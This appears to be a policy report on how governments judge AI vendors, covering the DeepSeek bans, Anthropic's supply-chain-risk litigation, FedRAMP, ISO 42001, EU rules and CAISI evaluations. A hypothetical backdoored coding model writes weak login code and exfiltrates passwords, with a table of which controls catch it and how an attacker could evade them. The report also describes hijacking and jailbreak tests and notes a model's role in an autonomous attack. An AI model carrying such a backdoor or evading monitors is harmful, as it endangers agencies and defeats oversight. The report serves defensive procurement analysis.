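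The Korean regulator let downloads resume in April 2025, after DeepSeek changed its practices. DeepSeek can fix a privacy fault, but it cannot remove its exposure to Chinese intelligence law by rewriting its privacy policy, so a ban based on that exposure has no obvious end.

Most of these measures were aimed at DeepSeek's app and online service rather than the weights that anyone can download. The Czech agency's warning excluded open DeepSeek models that users run locally with no connection to the company's servers. In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that Washington had designated as a Chinese military company. An agency avoids this problem if it runs the weights on an isolated machine. The committee also found that DeepSeek altered answers to fit the Communist Party's line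 "as required by Chinese law", and such slant can remain in a local copy if training put it into the weights.

| Risk | Chinese-hosted service | Chinese weights on the agency's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| The state obtains prompts and documents | At any time, through the host | Only if the model can reach outside networks, for instance as an agent with web tools |
| The state orders a change to the model | At any time, perhaps without the agency noticing | Only before the agency downloads a version |
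| The state cuts off access | At once | The copy keeps working, but new versions may stop |
| The developer planted a backdoor or slant | Possible | Possible |
| The agency wants to examine the model | It can only send prompts | It can also study the weights |

An American cloud company that hosts Chinese weights gives the agency much of the protection in the right-hand column, although the agency then has to trust the cloud company. The model's weaknesses remain whoever hosts it. In tests by CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow hijacking instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's location would not have revealed this weakness.

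US law is stricter for the military than for civilian agencies. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Department of War to bar AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems and restricts contractors' use of such AI on defense work. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have a federal council list AI from developers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would prohibit agencies from buying or using listed products without an exception.

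The China committee had already proposed banning federal purchases of Chinese models that April, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. In November 2026 its chairman was still asking for a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, which suggests that Congress had not enacted a general ban. Civilian agencies have GSA's contract terms on foreign control, which no longer require American-only AI.

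### How an American company became a supply-chain risk

An ownership check would not have flagged Anthropic. The company is American, and the Pentagon's security agency had vetted it for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In March 2026 the government nonetheless gave Anthropic a label it had never applied to a domestic company, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its injunction that month.

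The dispute began in the fall of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

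On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because designating Anthropic a risk implies that Claude is dangerous, while forcing the company to supply it implies that the government can't do without it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

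President Trump issued his order to federal agencies the next afternoon, giving the Department of War and some others six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order to contractors.

The risk assessment came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote it in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Anthropic a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

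Hegseth acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines that risk more broadly. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

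### The two sides' arguments

The government's best argument is that a military that builds a model into its operations has to know the model will work when an officer needs it, and Anthropic had reserved a say over some lawful uses. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked that episode to Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

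In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but thought the August ruling gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty" when a critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, also accepted that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability from the government's point of view.

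Government lawyers also argued at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, the vendor's motives matter more, because a buyer who cannot examine a model has to rely on its maker, though rival models are just as opaque.

Anthropic replied that it had stated its restrictions openly and could not have enforced them technically because it had no access to deployed models. The California court found nothing in the record to explain why the department's own tests of each new version would miss sabotage. The department had also begun auditing the Anthropic software it already used, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

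Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. After the designation, the company briefed officials on Mythos, its new model for defensive cybersecurity, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. On August 27, the California court struck down the Section 3252 designation and held that the wider measures were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and denied the company due process.

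The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 under the 2018 law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about frozen weights, they noted that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

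Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the verb "manipulate", which appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", as requiring deception. She pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking the same label. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand even though only one favored Anthropic.

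On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks the full court will probably take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defense work.

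### What the designation said about Claude

The designation contained almost no information about the model, which the government conceded was no riskier than its rivals. The D.C. Circuit reasoned about what Anthropic might do to later versions. Nobody presented a test in which Claude failed a military user because of a hidden function.

The dispute supports the prediction that a future Claude might refuse some military tasks, and an agency that needs those tasks done has a good reason to buy elsewhere. But the public refusal is, if anything, evidence against secret sabotage. A vendor that planned to corrupt its model would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet, because a public dispute invites closer inspection and may lose it the customer.

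The limits of the Section 3252 designation are also hard to reconcile with a fear of poisoned models. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation would not have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. A model with a hidden hostile purpose could do serious damage by writing flawed code for such a system. If officials had believed that Claude was such a model, this is one of the first uses they should have barred.

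Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a company can receive the label either for planting malicious code or for openly insisting on a contract term. Another agency therefore can't tell from the label alone which happened. It has to read the reasons for the decision, which in Anthropic's case were about a contract.

### How much ownership tells a buyer

Ownership is good evidence about whether a state can compel the vendor and whether the buyer has legal recourse, and some evidence about the vendor's intent. It provides very little evidence about misalignment, because American and Chinese developers using similar methods can each produce a model that pursues aims nobody chose.

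Poisoned data can affect domestic vendors as easily as foreign ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on text that Pliny the Liberator had put in public code repositories, but an American developer that collected the same files could have trained on it too. An ownership check also would not reveal a rogue employee at a domestic firm, even one recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 models come from domestic developers and 200 come from a rival state. Poisoned data or a rogue insider has put a backdoor into 2% of each group, or 16 domestic models and 4 foreign ones. The rival state has ordered backdoors put into 10 more of the foreign models. In all, 30 of the 1,000 models, or 3%, have a backdoor. An agency that buys only domestic models faces a rate of 16 in 800, or 2%.

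Domestic ownership has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in this example, which raises the agency's odds that the model has no backdoor from 32:1 to 49:1. A stricter ownership rule cannot raise them further, because every remaining backdoor got in by a route unrelated to ownership. For backdoors from poisoned data and rogue insiders alone, the ratio is exactly 1. Domestic ownership is stronger evidence if the rival state uses its power often, but outsiders cannot reliably learn how often it does.

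Checking only the vendor's ownership can miss a foreign developer of the underlying model. The House committees investigated Anysphere, the American company that makes Cursor, because it had built on a Chinese model. An agency that checked only Anysphere's ownership would have passed Cursor without asking who trained the model inside it.

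## Security certificates and data location

An ownership check cannot show whether hackers can get into a vendor's servers. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. The State Department noticed because it had paid for extra logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Data breaches are common, and IBM's 2025 survey put their average cost to a US organization at about $10 million.

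Governments use security certificates to reduce this risk. To earn one, a company usually lets an outside assessor check its records and systems against a published list of requirements. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* lists FedRAMP, data location, encryption and audit logs among the things public buyers should compare in AI bids.

### What a FedRAMP assessor checks

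FedRAMP's older route to certification, now called Rev5, dates from the program's start in 2011. The provider describes in writing how it meets a list of controls from a NIST catalog, more than 300 at the moderate level. An accredited assessor then reviews the documents, interviews staff, scans the systems and tries to break in. The newer route, 20x, launched in 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes it as the program's preferred approach. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the date Rev5 closes to new applicants.

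FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, outcomes that a provider can often verify automatically. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than 40. Each user or device should be able to reach only the resources it needs. Staff should sign in without passwords where feasible, or with a strong password and a second step that resists phishing. The provider should keep central logs that intruders cannot easily alter, limit traffic into and out of its machines, replace its digital keys regularly and test its recovery plans. The NIST controls behind the indicators also cover patching and encryption. An independent assessment must cover every indicator each year from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

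None of the indicators concerns what a model's weights have learned. The two on supply-chain risk come closest. One requires automatic monitoring of third-party software for "upstream vulnerabilities", which can catch a flaw only after someone has found and announced it. The other covers supply-chain risks in general, and in October 2026 FedRAMP linked it to NIST controls on how suppliers test their products and screen their developers. An assessor could read those controls broadly and ask who trained the model and what checks they ran. But NIST wrote them for ordinary software. One of them calls for static code analysis (searching source code for faults without running it), which can't be applied to weights because they have no source code.

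FedRAMP sorts 20x certificates into four classes. Class A is an entry level, and classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels, which reflect how much harm a breach would do. In late October 2026 Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, became the first company with a full Class C certificate. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certificate from the pilot phase and Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot Class B certificate. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the certification process.

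*FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, by the compliance consultancy Elevate, explains that FedRAMP certifies a service and each agency then decides whether to run it on its own systems. An agency worried about backdoors could require its own tests at that point, but it would have no earlier results from the certification to build on.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began moving AI chatbots for routine use by federal workers through a faster queue. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and role-based access, a guarantee that customer data would stay separate, a place in GSA's catalog, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. The criteria included no test of how the model behaves. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the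 list.

### New models in a certified service

A FedRAMP certificate covers a cloud service, and the models inside the service can change while the certificate stays valid. Until 2026, providers needed the government's permission before making a significant change. Now they can notify their customers instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) acknowledged that the old rule had been one of the largest incentives to build separate government versions of cloud products.

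FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) bases the deadline for giving notice on the kind of change. Adding a model to an approved AI service is "adaptive" if it exposes no federal data to a new service, and the provider must tell its customers within 10 business days after finishing the change. A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, for instance because the provider will train on that data, is "transformative", and the provider must give 30 business days' notice before starting.

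This is a sensible way to sort changes if the worry is data exposure. Agencies also get security improvements sooner, and a provider that has to keep an old version running for one customer may neglect that version. But the rule makes it harder for an agency to test a model before its staff use it. A new model can be far more capable than the last one, or have a backdoor the last one lacked, and still count as an adaptive change because the data goes to the same place. An agency that wants advance notice has to get it through the contract or its own settings.

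OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had its security authorization. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that one of these models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The attack gave agencies a reason to examine the new models closely, but it did not show that the authorization was wrong, because the authorization covered the security of the service.

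### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, at least concerns AI specifically. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to govern its AI work. The audit has two stages. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, auditors usually spend a day or two on the first, checking whether the company has designed a suitable system on paper. In the second, they interview staff, watch the processes at work and collect evidence that people follow them. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) outlines a companion standard for the firms that carry out these audits. It covers, for example, how long an audit should take and when to withdraw a certificate.

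Annex A of ISO 42001 lists 38 controls, including several on the quality and provenance of training data and the testing of a system before release. An auditor could therefore fault a developer for keeping no record of where its data came from, while a FedRAMP assessor would have little reason to do so. However, the developer has some choice over which controls apply. According to RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, it identifies its own risks, selects controls to match and justifies any it leaves out.

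The certificate is a statement that the company's management system meets the standard. AgentCertified, a compliance website, points out that the standard sets no technical requirements for individual AI systems. The auditor checks the developer's data procedure but does not search the data, so a developer can follow a good procedure exactly and still collect a poisoned web page. However, a developer with orderly records is somewhat more likely to catch poisoned data and much more likely to be able to trace it afterwards.

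Buyers should also check which activities the certificate covers. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, emphasizes that a company has to define its role toward each AI system within the audit's scope. A contractor might earn a genuine certificate for how it deploys other companies' models, but that certificate would provide no evidence about how those models were trained.

### Data location and foreign law

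Many governments want their data stored in their own country. Local courts and inspectors can then reach the machines that hold it, and a foreign government cannot send its police to seize them. But a foreign government may still have power over the company that runs the machines.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is. A US warrant can therefore reach a German ministry's documents on an American company's servers in Frankfurt. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to comply with a 2013 US warrant for emails it stored in Dublin and an appeals court ruled in the company's favor in 2016. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without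 French approval, though he said it had not happened.

Encryption can protect stored files from such an order if the agency alone holds the key. It helps less with an AI service because a model normally needs the prompt in readable form, which exposes the text on the host's machines at least briefly. Some processors can shield data from the host even while a program uses it, but the agency then has to trust the processor's maker.

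European sovereignty schemes try to measure foreign control directly. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assigns each provider an assurance level. The Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) describes the higher levels as data sovereignty (SEAL-2), technological autonomy (SEAL-3) and full sovereignty (SEAL-4). The provider also gets an overall score based on 48 criteria in eight categories, which range from legal jurisdiction and supply chain to environmental sustainability. The Commission has used the framework in its own cloud purchases. heise online's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* calls the criterion on access by non-EU authorities a direct response to the CLOUD Act.

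France's SecNumCloud, run by the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, is stricter about ownership. A qualified provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customer data there. Non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% of the company individually and 39% collectively. French policy steers the state's most sensitive cloud data to such providers. A provider can still depend on foreign technology. For example, S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense firm Thales, runs Google's cloud software and qualified in December 2025. This arrangement removes most of Google's access to the data, and therefore most of what a US court could order Google to hand over. It offers less protection against a cut-off, because S3NS still needs Google's updates.

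The EU has tried for years to agree on a single certificate for the whole bloc, known as EUCS. Drafts from 2022 and 2023 would have required providers certified at the highest level to be immune from non-EU law. France wanted this requirement, but several other countries opposed it as a barrier to American providers. A 2024 draft dropped it, but the argument continued, and the EU still had no such certificate when the Commission launched a wider sovereignty package in 2026. The Executive Brief's *EU launches sovereignty package with auditable UAL cloud rules* warned that the package's new assurance levels could confuse buyers, who already had French, German and Commission schemes to choose from.

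All of these schemes are better evidence than a data center's address of whether a foreign government could compel the host. They don't show how the model was trained, because a host that qualifies under SecNumCloud can run weights trained in California or Hangzhou.

### The EU AI Act's conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes many government uses as "high-risk", including deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and evaluating evidence in criminal cases. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

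The cybersecurity requirement obliges the provider, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent and detect attempts to poison the training data or tamper with pre-trained components. Backdoors usually enter models through such attacks, and neither FedRAMP's indicators nor a data-location rule includes a comparable requirement.

For most government uses, though, the provider assesses itself. It reviews its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark found on European toys and appliances. Outside assessors mainly review some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. Under the biometric procedure, the assessor gets access to the training data and, if it has exhausted other means of checking, to the model itself, which is much more than a FedRAMP assessor would ask for.

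The provider may also be a contractor that built its product on another company's model and cannot check how that company protected the training data. A separate EU code covers developers of general-purpose models. AgentCertified notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the assessment, although the paperwork overlaps.

None of this binds vendors yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so even after those dates it won't help a defense ministry that is buying such systems.

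### The Pentagon's unfinished AI security framework

In December 2025, US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) ordered the Department of War to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It applies to weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness. Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract with the department would have to follow it, and the strictest rules would apply only to the most capable systems. The framework would therefore cover a developer that never handles government data, but GSA's clause may not.

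Congress told the department to weigh this security against the harm of slowing AI development, and it set no date for finishing the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* notes that the only deadline, June 16, 2026, was for a status report to Congress. After that date, Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC* still described the framework as under development. Elevate lists "core requirements" for contractors, including an inventory of their AI systems, but the statute contains no such list.

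The framework is also supposed to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive government information. The department suspended the program's second phase in July after complaints about the cost to small firms. That phase would have brought in outside assessors from November 10, 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). For now, contractors mostly assess themselves against a NIST standard of 110 requirements, and the government inspects a selection.

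Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the pause in September. She said in a speech that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment captures a single moment (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She has a point, since attackers find new weaknesses between assessments. But a self-assessment also captures only a single moment, and it removes the outside assessor who might have contradicted the contractor.

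Two other measures would provide evidence about the model. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the same defense law gives the department until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance and testing. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed new reporting duties for companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more. The required disclosures listed in Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) include who can access the weights, any sabotage of the model or its data, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill had not passed, and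 it would cover only what the companies had noticed.

### A backdoored model in a certified data center

In a hypothetical case, an agency runs an open-weight coding model in a domestic data center with every relevant security certificate. The developer is honest, but someone poisoned its training data, which gave the model a backdoor. Whenever a project mentions the agency's payment system, the model writes login code with a subtle weakness that an attacker can use later. If it is working as an agent at the time, it also tries to send stored passwords to a server abroad.

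If a model already contains a backdoor when the developer releases it, the weights still arrive with the correct hash, because nobody has altered the file since. Supply-chain monitoring finds nothing because no vulnerability database mentions the model. The data center encrypts the file, restricts who can access it and checks regularly that it has not changed. These are the right precautions against an intruder who wants to swap the weights, but they leave the original backdoor in place.

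Then a programmer opens the payment project. The table shows how each control bears on the model's two actions.

| Control | Sending passwords abroad | Writing weak login code |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access rights | The agent may be unable to open the password file | No effect, because the agent is supposed to write code |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Block the connection | No effect, because the answer goes to an authorized user |
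| Logs and monitoring | Record the attempt and may raise an alarm | At most record what looks like a normal answer |
| Encryption | No effect on an agent that has permission to read the file | No effect |
| Patching | No effect until someone discovers the backdoor | No effect until someone discovers the backdoor |
| Backups | Restore damaged systems, along with the same model | Restore the same model |
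| Domestic location | No effect on what the model attempts | No effect |

The controls would probably stop the attempted theft, and an alert analyst who asked why a coding tool was contacting a foreign server might uncover the backdoor. The weak login code, however, leaves the data center as an ordinary answer to an ordinary request. If someone finds the flaw months later, investigators could use good logs to find which other projects received similar code, but only if the agency had chosen to keep the model's answers.

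A certificate can therefore reduce the damage from a backdoor even though it is no evidence that the model lacks one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has this backdoor, which would cost the agency $40 million through stolen passwords and $10 million through weak code. Without the controls, the expected loss is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. The controls do not change the 2% chance, but if they stop nine in ten of the thefts, the backdoor's average cost through stolen passwords falls to $4 million and the expected loss falls to 2% of $14 million, or $280,000.

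The saving would be smaller if the attacker planned around the controls. FedRAMP publishes its indicators, so an attacker can learn that certified services restrict outbound traffic and design a backdoor that works only through the model's normal answers. To catch that, the agency would have to examine the answers, for instance by having someone who did not rely on the same model review the login code before the agency used it.

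## Tests of how the model behaves

An agency can also test how the coding model behaves before any programmer uses it. The US and British governments have set up bodies that specialize in such tests, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. By October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its public test results appeared under the old name.

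### How the tests work

A buyer needs to know whether a model can do the job. Capability benchmarks test this with tasks whose answers a grader can check, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing faults in real software. Public benchmarks tend to overstate models' abilities because the tasks can end up in the training data, so CAISI keeps some of its own tasks private. In one of them, PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another programming language and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result.

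Testers check for jailbreaks by sending requests the model should refuse, then sending them again with known tricks for getting past refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 openly malicious requests about hacking and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Another model graded the answers. CAISI also measured how much of the requested detail each answer contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

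To test for hijacking, CAISI runs the model as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions in one of them. It counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task. Some of the attacks come from public sources, and others come from an automated system that tries many attacks against a particular model to find those that work best, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

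To test a model for slant, testers ask it politically sensitive questions and check the answers for false or misleading claims that a government promotes. The result depends on who decides which claims are misleading, and it covers only the narratives the testers chose to look for.

### CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI's first large comparison of Chinese and American models, published on September 30, 2025. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

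The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed planted instructions 12 times as often as leading US models. Hijacked agents in a simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

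These two findings matter to different buyers. An agency whose own analysts use the model has little reason to fear that they will ask it for malware, but if the model reads incoming mail, any stranger can try to hijack it. For a public chatbot, jailbreaks are the more immediate problem.

DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, though the rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. An agency that tested only in English would have seen less than half of the effect that appeared in Chinese. The test used what Axios described as "politically sensitive questions", so the rates are weak evidence of how often slant would appear in an agency's ordinary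 work.

### Objections to the design

The weakest part of the study is probably the cost comparison. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI acknowledged limits in this comparison, and Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reported the objection that it left out newer, cheaper versions. CAISI could hardly have included the latest version, because DeepSeek released it, along with a price cut, the day before the study came out. But the finding no longer held the next spring, when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

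In the security comparison, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers but reached the closed American models through their developers' cloud services. Any filters those services applied would count in the American models' favor. The comparison is fair for an agency choosing between these two setups, but less fair as a measure of what each developer's training achieved. An agency that hosted DeepSeek's weights could also add its own filters.

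A ratio also doesn't show how serious a weakness is. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and an agency might accept an agent that strangers can hijack 1% of the time but not 5%. The agency needs the absolute rates for the kind of work it plans to give the agent.

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the result as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A sponsor who wants a particular answer can influence which tests are run and which comparisons are emphasized, so there is reason for others to repeat the work. They can do so because the weights are public, although they would have to replace the private benchmarks. The possibility of political influence is not enough reason to dismiss a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. Lutnick made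 a larger error by generalizing from three models by one developer to all foreign AI, a conclusion that CAISI's own later tests undermined.

### What the 2026 tests added

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is most useful to a buyer for its comparison of the developer's results with CAISI's own. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was about eight months behind. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't invent them. The difference lay largely in the choice of tests. V4 came within five percentage points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public benchmark of software faults (74% to 79%) but trailed by 16 points on the private PortBench (44% to 60%). CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop any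 because of how V4 scored.

To get a single figure for each model, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The formula is:

probability that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

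In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against it. It resisted the automated attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. A buyer who had concluded from the DeepSeek study that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

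GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on known software flaws without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so tests that rely on prompting give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it.

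Later that month the British and American bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The assessment covers only hacking. In one test, K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, K3 had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

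The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that K3 could break into a well-run agency. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test is a useful warning to officials who protect government networks about what attackers can now download, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to buy K3, because a model's hacking skill is weak evidence of whether it will leak a file or follow a planted instruction.

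Government testers have since moved into chemistry. In October 2026 the data firm Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, built with CAISI, about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models were right roughly half the time, and that models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sought comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model's help. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first shared guidance from a network of testing bodies in ten jurisdictions.

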